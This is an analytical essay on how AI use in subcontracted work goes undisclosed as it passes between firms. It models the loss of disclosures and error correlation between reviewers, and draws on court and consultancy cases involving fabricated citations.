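# Tracing undisclosed AI contributions through chains of subcontracted work

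## Subcontracted work and what it means to disclose AI use

A firm subcontracts when it hires others to do part of the work it has agreed to do. Software systems, engineering studies, safety assessments and research reports often pass through several firms before reaching the buyer. Any of those firms may now give some of the work to an AI system, usually a large language model. This is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes prose and code on request. Publishers, universities and software projects have written rules on disclosing such use, mostly for the simple case in which one author hands a text to one reader. In a chain of contracts, the person who used the AI and the person who relies on the result may never meet.

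An AI contribution is any part of a delivered work that an AI system wrote, analysed, translated or decided, however much a person edited it afterwards. A link in the chain is any person or firm that receives work, changes or combines it, and passes it on. A handover is the point at which work passes from one link to the next. The prime contractor is the firm that holds the contract with the final client and is responsible for everyone below it. A supplier's tier is the number of contracts between it and that client.

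### One report, four links

Suppose a county council wants to know whether its old flood embankment would survive a higher river. The council hires an engineering consultancy. The consultancy has expertise in rivers but not soils, so it hires a specialist firm for the ground investigation. That firm is short of staff that month, so it hires a freelance analyst to process the data from sixty boreholes.

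The analyst pastes the borehole logs into a language model, which sorts the soil into layers, writes a script to calculate the strength of each layer, and drafts eleven pages of text. The analyst checks twenty of the sixty boreholes against the original logs and rewrites the opening. At this point, only the analyst knows the full extent of the AI contribution. The two-page freelance agreement the analyst signed covers confidentiality and payment but not AI. The analyst hands on a Word file and a spreadsheet, while the conversation with the model stays on the analyst's laptop.

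An engineer at the specialist firm reads the section, corrects two values that look too high, moves the text into the firm's template and exports a PDF. The engineer knows who wrote the draft, which seems sound. The firm signs a statement that a qualified engineer has reviewed the work. The consultancy then copies one table and four conclusions from the PDF into a 200-page report. It knows the specialist firm's reputation but has never heard of the analyst, and it signs a certificate that it prepared the report with reasonable skill and care. The council knows the names on the cover. It signs for delivery, pays, publishes the report and uses it to decide whether to raise the embankment.

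Nobody in this example has lied. But if a resident asks the council where the strength value for borehole 41 came from, the council has to pass the question back through three handovers to the analyst, the only person who could answer it.

### Why the client has one contract

If the council had hired all three suppliers itself, it would have had to combine their work and, if the embankment failed, determine which of them was at fault. With a single contract, it gets one report at one price and one firm to hold responsible. The consultancy chooses the specialists, carries the risk of their mistakes and charges for doing so.

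In English and American law, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a principle called privity. The council has no contract with the analyst, so it ordinarily has no right to demand the analyst's files. Clients can reserve a right to approve subcontractors, or insist on a flow-down clause, a term that the prime contractor must repeat in its contracts with subcontractors. These terms need to be agreed before the work starts.

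Without such a term, there may be no duty to mention AI. For American federal contracts, National Law Review's *Can Government Contractors Use AI?* (2026) says that contractors remain responsible for what they deliver, whatever tools they used, and in many cases need not disclose AI used only for internal drafting or research. It adds that the analysis changes when AI materially affects the performance of the contract, handles sensitive government information, or is mentioned in the contract itself. Using AI to calculate soil strength would probably count as material, but the analyst, who is best placed to notice this, has never seen the main contract.

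### Four questions in place of one

A client who asks "Did you use AI?" usually wants to know four things: whether anyone used it, for which part of the work, who checked the result, and who is responsible if it is wrong. For the embankment, the full answer would be that the analyst used a model to classify the soil, write the calculation and draft the section; that the analyst checked a third of the boreholes and an engineer read the text for plausibility; and that the consultancy is responsible to the council for any errors.

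The council knows only the last of these facts, which is easy to mistake for the others. A signature on a report establishes who is liable for errors, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked for them.

Even authors who sign their own work, with no contractor in between, tend to answer only part of this. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists about what an AI disclosure should contain and compared their answers with 13,867 actual statements from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 or accepted at EMNLP 2025. Of the respondents, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. Authors mainly described the tasks they had used AI for, most often editing text, which 96.5% of the ICLR statements and 81.4% of the EMNLP ones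 mentioned, although respondents thought it rarely needed disclosing.

The respondents were volunteers from a single field, and their opinions varied a good deal, but they responded similarly to changes in human supervision. When Mohapatra and Pruthi described a task as loosely supervised, with the AI doing most of the work, the perceived need for disclosure rose by about half a point on a five-point scale. Close human supervision lowered it by nearly as much.

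### How much AI

A yes-or-no declaration also fails for the simpler reason that it doesn't show how much AI was used. The analyst who let a spelling checker correct a typing error and the one who sent on eleven unread pages can both truthfully tick "yes". *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels instead, modelled on the car industry's levels for self-driving. The right-hand column applies them to the embankment.

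| Level | What the AI did | In the soil section |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Nothing | The analyst reads the logs and writes by hand |
| 1, automation | Basic correction, such as spelling | A checker fixes typing errors |
| 2, brainstorming | Ideas, outlines or summaries; a person writes the text | A model suggests which kinds of failure to consider |
| 3, moderate | Generated parts that are not the focus and leave the meaning alone | A model writes the code that draws the charts |
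| 4, major | A share comparable to a human co-author's | A model sorts the layers and drafts the text, and the analyst reworks it |
| 5, full | The whole document, whatever editing follows | The analyst sends on the model's draft as it stands |

With a level attached, the council would at least know whether it was dealing with a typing error or a soil classification. But the boundaries between levels are rough. Correcting grammar with a dedicated tool counts as level 1, while asking a language model to lightly edit a paragraph for spelling and grammar puts the text at level 3. A work that mixes media takes the highest level found in any of them, so a video game with human-written code and AI-generated music is rated 4, and the buyer still has to ask where AI was used. Level 5 covers both a draft that an expert spent a week verifying and one that nobody opened.

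*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) addresses that last gap. Xexéo argues that no single scale is enough because the things a reader cares about vary independently. For example, text can be AI-generated and thoroughly reviewed, or written by a person and never checked. Xexéo therefore grades each segment of a document, which can be as small as a paragraph, on separate scales. The core scales cover how far existing text was altered, how new text was produced, and what review it received. The review scale runs from none through automated checks, partial human review and full human review to independent validation. Optional scales cover the purpose of the AI use, who directed it, and whether anyone could reconstruct the process.

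On these scales, the soil section is text generated in a long exchange with a model and partly reviewed by a person. It is traceable for the analyst, who has the complete log, but not for the council, which has no record of the exchange.

Xexéo concedes that more scales bring fatigue, inconsistent grading and false precision, and recommends the full set only where the stakes justify it. Neither scheme solves the problem of subcontracted work that arrives without a rating. Under Goumiri and colleagues' scheme, a work that incorporates a level 3 component counts as level 3 itself, but this works only if the component comes with its rating. The consultancy, working from an unmarked PDF, could rate its report at level 1 in good faith.

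### Disclosure, records, attestations and detectors

There are four means by which a client might learn more, and people often treat them as interchangeable.

A disclosure is a statement by a link in the chain that AI was used, and for what. It can address all four questions, since its writer can include anything they know, but its reliability depends on the writer's honesty and care. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph disclosure, complete in every respect, in 95 ICLR submissions. Shared authors did not explain the repetition, and a detector flagged the statement itself as AI-written.

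A provenance record is information about who or what made a piece of work and how, kept with the work or linked to it. Examples include saved prompts, successive drafts and commit trailers, which are structured lines at the end of a code change's description where a programmer can name an AI tool. These records are good evidence of whether AI was involved and in which part, and they can show who checked the work if the check was recorded. They cannot establish who is responsible for the work, because that depends on the contracts. They are also easy to lose. Goumiri and colleagues point out that compressing a file or converting its format, as in the engineer's export to PDF, can strip out the data embedded in it.

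An attestation is a signed statement that something is true of a work or process. The signature may be legal, such as a director's name under a certificate, or cryptographic, meaning a code computed with a secret key that lets others check who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Of the four means, attestation best establishes who is accountable, but everything else it can establish is limited by what the signer knows. If the consultancy certified that its report contained no AI contribution, the certificate would be false even though the signature was genuine.

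Detection needs nobody's cooperation. It uses a program called a detector to estimate whether AI produced a finished piece of text or code. A detector can sometimes identify roughly which part AI produced, but it cannot show who checked the work or who is liable for it. Detectors also make mistakes, including false positives, in which they mark a person's own work as AI-made. The figure for borehole 41 in the embankment report would give a detector no style to analyse, because it is a number in a table.

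### Four reasons for silence

If the council had looked for a mention of AI and found none, it could not have known why. Someone may have hidden the AI use, and not necessarily to commit fraud. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a disclosure can lower readers' opinion of a work, and that admitting to help with translation can mark the writer as a non-native speaker. Or someone may have forgotten to mention it, perhaps because the analyst used the model in March for a report delivered in September, or because the AI was one function among many in ordinary office software.

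People who receive outside work often do not ask whether AI was used. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular code repositories on GitHub, where outsiders routinely submit work to a project's maintainers. It found 118 with a policy on AI use by contributors and counted 60 that required disclosure. That count is too high, because it includes the Electron project, whose policy only encourages disclosure. The search covered contribution guidelines and dedicated policy files, so it may have missed rules kept elsewhere. Some projects asked contributors to disclose only "significant" or "substantial" use and left them to decide what that meant. Four projects, including the database project ClickHouse, which compared AI to a keyboard, stated that they did not require disclosure.

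The remaining case arises only in chains of subcontracted work. If the analyst had written in the covering email that a model drafted the section and that boreholes 21 to 60 still needed checking, the engineer might have read this, meant to deal with it, filed the email and forwarded the document without it. The analyst would have disclosed the AI use, but the council would still not know about it or about the unchecked boreholes.

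These cases call for different remedies. A penalty may deter someone from hiding AI use, but it doesn't help when a disclosure is left behind in an email. A question on the delivery form might have caught three of the four cases. In all four, the client receives no disclosure and may learn of the AI use only after delivery, as the Australian government did with a report by the consultancy Deloitte in 2025.

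### Why "no AI" is no longer a safe assumption

A few years ago, a client could assume that work delivered without any mention of AI had been done without it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a random sample of American employees, reports that 32% used AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026. Daily use was 16% overall, 24% in professional services and 44% in technology. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026), an analysis of Gallup's second-quarter figures, reports that writing and editing was the most common purpose, named by 51% of those who used AI.

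The habit is stronger among programmers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents do so every day. This figure may not hold for programmers in general because, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions, respondents chose to take part and found the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels. In the same survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who work in a business of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year, which may be a sign that subcontracting chains will grow longer.

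Small individual rates of AI use add up quickly across a chain. If ten people in professional services work on a report, and each independently has a 24% chance of being a daily AI user, the chance that the group includes no daily users is 0.76 to the tenth power, or about 6%. This figure is only a rough guide, because colleagues' habits are not independent and a daily user may have kept AI away from this particular job. But a firm that wanted to promise its client "no AI" would have to ask its own people first. Kemp reports that one in five American employees do not know whether their organisation has adopted AI tools.

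## How AI use drops out of the record between contractors

A firm that questions its own staff learns only about their AI use. For the rest of the chain, it depends on other people to record what they did and pass that record along. In the embankment example, this information can fail to reach the firm in four ways.

An analyst at a specialist firm may never record that they used AI. If they run borehole logs through a personal AI account and tell no one, the firm has no usage records to search. The information is usually lost for good, because an auditor six months later can only ask the analyst what they remember.

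Even when someone records AI use, the note can be lost in copying. Suppose the analyst adds a margin comment to the Word file saying "soil classes by AI, 21 to 60 not checked". Even if the comment survives the export to PDF, it isn't next to any of the parts that the consultancy copies. People tend to put a disclosure in one place, such as a methods paragraph, and later readers copy the parts they need from elsewhere in the document.

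Someone may also delete the note disclosing AI use on purpose, though not always to deceive. An editor may remove it because they think it looks untidy in a client document, or a manager may remove it because they worry about how the client will react. Some Linux kernel maintainers remove AI tags from code they accept.

Finally, the next person in the chain may have nowhere to record the AI use. The engineer has read the comment and would answer truthfully if asked. But the consultancy hasn't asked, and the delivery form has boxes only for author, reviewer, date and revision number, so the engineer leaves it out.

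A disclosure can also become too vague to be useful as it passes between contractors. By the time the analyst's comment reaches the council, it may have become "AI tools supported parts of the analysis", which is true but doesn't mention boreholes 21 to 60.

### The arithmetic of four handovers

Small losses multiply. Take a chain with four handovers, one more than in the embankment example, and suppose that someone in it used AI. Let the maker disclose this with probability 0.5, and let each handover preserve the statement with probability 0.8. These inputs are illustrative. The chance that the disclosure reaches the client is

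0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.205,

or about 20%. Each firm in the middle can fairly claim that it passes on most of what it receives, and the client still misses four disclosures in five.

How often disclosures reach the client determines how much the client can learn when one is missing. If 600 of 1,000 reports contain an AI contribution, about 123 of those 600 arrive with a disclosure and 477 without one. The 400 reports made without AI also arrive without one, so 877 reports have no disclosure. Of these, 477, or 54%, contain AI. Before opening the report, the client would have estimated a 60% chance that it contained AI, so the missing disclosure lowers the estimate by six percentage points.

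The same calculation shows which repairs would help.

| Maker discloses | Each handover preserves | Disclosure reaches client | Chance of AI, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 41% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 73% | 29% |

If everyone at the start of the chain disclosed their AI use and nothing else changed, more than half of the disclosures would still be lost. In this example, passing on every disclosure helps slightly more than perfect honesty at the start, and the advantage grows with the length of the chain. Even in the last row, where everybody behaves well, a report that doesn't mention AI has more than a one in four chance of containing AI contributions.

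The model assumes that handovers fail independently, which is too simple. If a prime contractor's template has no box for AI use, the disclosure is lost on every job, and a client who buys only from that contractor will never receive one. The model also assumes that nobody later in the chain notices the AI use and discloses it.

A promise of "no AI" is doubtful when ten people work on one report, and riskier when a prime contractor makes it on behalf of ten suppliers. If each supplier independently had a 50% chance of using AI, the promise would be true about one time in a thousand. To be 95% sure of it, the prime contractor would need each supplier to have about a 99.5% chance of not using AI. The odds would improve if the suppliers followed a common policy, but the prime contractor would need to know that they did.

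### An outline that passed between two law firms

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, shows a handover in unusual detail because the people involved had to explain it under oath. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented the plaintiff, Jackie Lacey. Work passed between them, although they were co-counsel and neither was the other's subcontractor.

In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master (someone a court appoints to handle part of a case), asked for a further brief on which documents State Farm could withhold. His order and the lawyers' declarations, filed in the federal trial court for central California (C.D. Cal. 2025), make it possible to trace events day by day.

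On 9 April a senior partner at Ellis George, who was preparing for another trial, emailed an outline to K&L Gates. The partner had used three AI tools to gather some of the outline's case law but did not mention them. The K&L Gates associate who wrote the brief found further cases on the legal database Westlaw and checked those, but did not check the outline's citations. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and believed the firm would have checked them already.

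The draft, now a complete brief written by another firm, then went back to the Ellis George partner, the only person who knew where its AI-made citations had come from. The partner approved it on 13 April, and Ellis George took over finalising and filing. A K&L Gates partner presumed that this would include a citation check, while the Ellis George partner assumed that someone had already done one.

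Wilner read the brief on 14 April, found two of its authorities persuasive and looked them up. One decision did not contain the quotation attributed to it, and the other did not seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers, and two hours later they sent a corrected version without those two items. They wrote that the references had been "inadvertently included" but did not mention AI, and the corrected version still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

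The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to state under oath who was responsible and whether anyone had used AI. They answered on 18 April. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Nine days after sending the outline, the Ellis George partner who had made it could not say whether a tool had invented the material or whether the errors came from copying results into notes.

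The K&L Gates partner swore that the firm had not used AI in its own work on the brief, and explained that it blocked its lawyers' access to such tools until they had completed training. Wilner had no reason to doubt the declarations. If Lacey had asked K&L Gates on 11 April to certify that it had not used AI, the firm could have honestly done so, even though the draft contained invented cases.

Wilner held both firms responsible. He wrote that sending the material on without disclosing its origin had put the receiving lawyers "in harm's way", but that they should have checked it, and he found that they had never asked whether the outline came from AI. He judged the firms' collective conduct tantamount to bad faith and ordered them to pay $31,100 between them, but penalised no individual lawyer. He also refused to consider the briefs and denied the requests for documents that the briefs supported.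 Lacey, whom he called clearly not at fault, therefore lost the motion but paid none of the money.

The truth came out within four days because Wilner checked the sources and could demand sworn answers from both firms. The council in the flood embankment case has no such power over the analyst. Even Wilner nearly missed the problem. He wrote that the invented cases had almost ended up in a judicial order, from which other lawyers could have cited them.

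### One contractor, and a disclosure of the wrong thing

The best-known consultancy cases involve simpler chains. Deloitte's review of a welfare compliance system had one contractor and one client, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Most of the information about AI use was lost inside Deloitte, and some was lost between the department and the public.

Deloitte used AI in two ways. It said in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, that it had proposed using a language model to analyse the system's code. The employment department assessed the proposal, agreed to it, and licensed and hosted the tool itself. As the review was ending, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house system called MyAssist for two publishing tasks: to shorten a summary of a court case, and to "complete and format" the citations, for which the team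 supplied a list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide.

Some of the completed citations referred to works that did not exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report in July. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told Fortune (2025) he had alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references". On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list that included two books whose supposed author had confirmed she never wrote them. Emails released by the department show that a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, forwarded the list to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day.

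Deloitte and its client, the employment department, disagree about what the firm told the department next. In the September letter, Deloitte assured the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw replied on 8 September that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. She had learned of the AI use from Deloitte's letter to the finance department. She also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

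Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, which the Australian Greens put at less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract (*Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). On 26 September it sent a corrected report with a letter listing the changes, including a new passage in the methodology recording the AI tool that the department had agreed to. The original had evidently omitted this, although both parties knew about the tool and the department was running it on its own cloud service.

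The letter's list of changes does not include disclosing the AI used on the citations. If the revised report makes only those changes, readers will learn that AI helped analyse the code, where nobody had reported a problem, but not that it completed the footnotes, where the errors were. A disclosure written after a scandal may settle whether someone used AI while pointing readers to the wrong part of the work.

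Deloitte's account of its checking changed too. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. On 14 October, Joanne Gorton, chief executive of Deloitte in Australia, apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Another corrected version replaced the report on 3 February 2026, according to the public page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

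### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's health service. This case also involved one contractor and one client. The province paid about C$1.6 million for the plan and published it in May 2025 with no mention of AI. The Canadian Press obtained the 2023 contract and reported in *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) that it contained no terms on AI, so Deloitte had no specific duty under it to disclose AI use.

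The Independent, a local news outlet, found the problem by contacting the researchers whose work the plan cited. It reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four citations were to papers that did not exist or appeared not to. The plan supported its claim that retention payments save money with a study of the cost-effectiveness of retaining rural nurses, which it credited to Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing. MacLeod replied that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

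The story appeared on 22 November 2025. The following Tuesday, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed spokesperson said Deloitte had not used AI to write the report but had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. The spokesperson thus disclosed that someone had used AI and roughly where, but not who checked the result. The spokesperson also treated the citations as separate from the writing, although they were the evidence for any reader deciding whether retention payments work.

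The province began changing its procurement documents within days, and bidders must now declare any AI they intend to use. Holding Deloitte to account for the old report proved harder. The province's accounting regulator opened an investigation, but Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, reports that the regulator cannot investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the plan. A client may know the name on a report's cover but not which company is responsible for it or which regulator oversees that company. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, adds that, according to internal emails, Deloitte helped draft the government's reply to the news outlet's investigation.

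In the same province, AI use may also have entered a document after its authors handed it over. The Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools, turned out in September 2025 to cite sources that did not exist. Its authors, Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, said the errors had probably arisen inside the government after they submitted their draft. The education department later called the AI-generated references unacceptable and promised strict review of AI use within government, which Brake (2026), in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, reads as apparent support for their account. If they are right, they could have honestly answered "no" when asked about AI use, so anyone tracing an AI contribution also has to ask the people who edited and published the work.

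None of these cases involves a paid subcontractor who hid AI use from a prime contractor, the situation the loss model describes, but that does not show that such cases are rare. All four were discovered because someone looked up a reference and could not find it. That check works on invented books and court decisions, but not on a soil classification or a plausible paragraph. A prime contractor that catches AI errors in a subcontractor's draft also has a strong reason to fix them quietly, since it is responsible to the client for both firms' work.

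### What disclosure costs the person who makes it

The model's first input, the maker's willingness to disclose, depends partly on what happens to people who do. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in *The Transparency Dilemma*, using tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art, and disclosures by different kinds of people, including supervisors and subordinates. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

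The penalty appeared whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes similar evidence from two older journalism experiments, which found that people believed news less when generative AI had written it. Both sets of findings may soon be out of date. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, leave open whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable.

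In their later experiments, Schilke and Reimann also tested what happens when a third party reveals the AI use. Trust fell further than it did after a voluntary or mandatory disclosure. This gives suppliers who expect to be found out a reason to disclose. But a supplier who thinks only of reputation will weigh the certain, smaller loss of trust from disclosure against the possible, larger loss from exposure. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure (an illustrative ratio), silence has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure reduces trust five times as much, the threshold falls to 20%.

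A long chain makes that bet more attractive. The embankment analyst's work passes through three handovers before it reaches the council under someone else's logo, and readers can't look up the numbers in it. If the AI use came out, the newspapers would name the consultancy. The analyst might lose the specialist firm's business, which is a real deterrent for a freelancer with few clients but a weak one for someone who works through an online marketplace.

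Firms in the middle of the chain have even less reason to disclose AI use. If the specialist firm tells the consultancy that its analyst used a model, it risks losing trust for something it did not do, and it also reveals that it subcontracted the work. The experiments tested people disclosing their own AI use, so they do not measure this directly. But if clients react to a relayed disclosure as they do to a personal one, the loss model's preservation rate of 0.8 may be too high.

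Suppliers also have a financial reason not to disclose AI use. Suppose the analyst quotes forty hours at £60, or £2,400, and finishes in fifteen hours with a model. Disclosing the model invites the specialist firm to offer £900. The specialist firm has the same problem one tier up if it bills the consultancy for forty hours plus a margin. A fixed price protects both on this job but not when they bid for the next. Clients have begun to reason this way. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that governments should assume consultancies use AI and expect better reports from them, because the tools save time and money. He was asking for more work at the same fee, not a discount, but either demand may give a supplier a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

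Some clients want their suppliers to use AI, so suppliers can't always avoid the problem by avoiding AI. In the *Lacey* case in the Central District of California, the K&L Gates partner mentioned in a declaration that clients increasingly demand that their lawyers become familiar with such tools. A supplier can therefore be under pressure to use AI and to charge less because of it, and can also lose some trust by admitting it.

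Many people don't tell even their own employer that they used AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented AI-made work as their own. The figure depends on people admitting to concealment, so it may be too low. Information about AI use is therefore often lost before the work leaves the firm that made it.

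## What reviewers of code and safety documents lose when AI use is hidden

Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they decide where to look, and how closely, based partly on who they think made the work. They may read a senior engineer's calculation quickly but check the assumptions in a graduate's first safety report line by line, because graduates tend to make mistakes there. When the record omits AI use, reviewers plan their checks around a mistaken belief about who made the work.

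Suppose that three of the sixty boreholes in the embankment report have the wrong soil class. If a tired person made these errors at random, a check of any twenty boreholes would have about a 71% chance of catching at least one. Suppose instead that a language model misread an abbreviation used only by the second drilling crew, which drilled boreholes 58 to 60. The analyst, who checked boreholes 1 to 20, would find nothing however careful they were. An engineer who knew about the model might have checked one log from each crew and found the error in ten minutes.

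The engineer can also misjudge how much checking the work needs. In the earlier illustration with four handovers, 54% of the reports that arrived without a disclosure contained AI-generated work, so a reviewer who assumed that these reports were entirely human work would be wrong about more than half of them.

### How a model's mistakes differ from a tired colleague's

People leave clues to their mistakes in how they write. A junior engineer who doesn't understand a method often writes vaguely about it, and a tired one tends to make typing errors on the same pages as arithmetic errors. A language model can write equally smooth prose about a value it read correctly and a value it invented, so a reviewer who looks for errors where the writing is rough will look in the wrong places.

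A model's competence can also depend on how the question is worded. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) tested models on technical specifications, the part of a nuclear plant's licence that sets its operating limits. Accuracy reached 100% in some tests, but a slight change to the prompt produced wrong answers. A person who can read these specifications can usually still do so when a colleague rephrases the question. An engineer who questions the analyst about the method therefore learns what the analyst understands, but may learn little about the spreadsheet.

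The largest recent evidence on code comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which examined 302,600 code changes explicitly marked as involving an AI tool. Automatic checkers were run on the code before and after each change. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Of the problems tracked, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Most of the problems (89.3%) were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. These figures don't show that AI writes worse code than people do, because they include no comparable human changes.

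One of their examples shows why such errors get past a quick read. In an Intel project, GitHub Copilot replaced a bare number with a named constant, which is usually good style, but never defined the constant. The new line looked better than the old one but crashed when it ran, and it stayed in the project for more than three weeks.

Models also repeat their mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve mostly small or older models solve 224 programming problems, and inspected some of the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs, and four of the models had written 209 of them. When a reviewer finds a model's mistake, it therefore makes sense to search for every place where the same situation arises, including in other people's work. Checking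 what else someone did that afternoon makes more sense when the mistake was their own.

### Two checks that may amount to one

Safety work often relies on a second check. If two checkers each miss a given flaw 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. But if the flaws that fool one checker tend to fool the other, the figure is higher. For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the probability that both miss is

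p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always miss the same flaws. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

Engineers were arguing about the size of ρ long before language models. Some had proposed running several versions of a program side by side and taking the majority's output, on the assumption that versions written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran all 27 on a million more.

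Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Several students had made the same conceptual mistakes. For example, four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and the student with the most experience of such systems made several.

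Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one small program, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one. Their experiment also means that a second human reviewer was never fully independent, so the harm from hidden AI use depends on how much further it raises the correlation between reviewers' errors.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. Tools from several vendors were given the original specification, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different tools often didn't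 help. There were 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same tests. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Tests outside programming have also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred on a legal test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting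 errors of models from three vendors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

None of these figures can directly replace ρ, because the 60% and 87% describe only questions that both models got wrong, and the forecasting result concerns the size of errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) offers a closer match. It measures how often two models both accept a false claim, much as two reviewers might both miss a flaw. Using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, it found that errors across 15 models correlated at 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. For the models' written answers, the overall correlation was 0.25.

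The table puts these correlations into the formula, for two checkers who each miss 10% of flaws.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss a flaw | Second checker misses a flaw that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.26 (different model families) | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.36 (same model family) | 4.2% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 100% |

Switching to another family of models reduces the share of flaws that both checkers miss only from 4.2% to 3.3%. In Gorbett and colleagues' own data, the benefit was even smaller, and it disappeared with another type of classifier. Using a better second checker helps more. If it misses 5% of flaws instead of 10%, and the correlation stays at 0.36, both checkers miss about 2.9%.

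The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than most of those in these experiments and will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes won't necessarily be independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

### The same model on both sides of a handover

Suppose that before delivering the soil section, the analyst asks a model to check the spreadsheet against the borehole logs, and it reports no errors. Months later, a reviewer at the consultancy gives the same model the same files and request, and it again reports no errors. Neither the analyst nor the reviewer has lied, but the consultancy now has clean checks from two firms, both produced by the same model.

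If each check misses 10% of flaws, the consultancy would expect both to miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%. Out of 200 flaws in a year's reports, eight or nine would reach clients instead of two. The number could be higher if the model also did the soil classification, since Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims.

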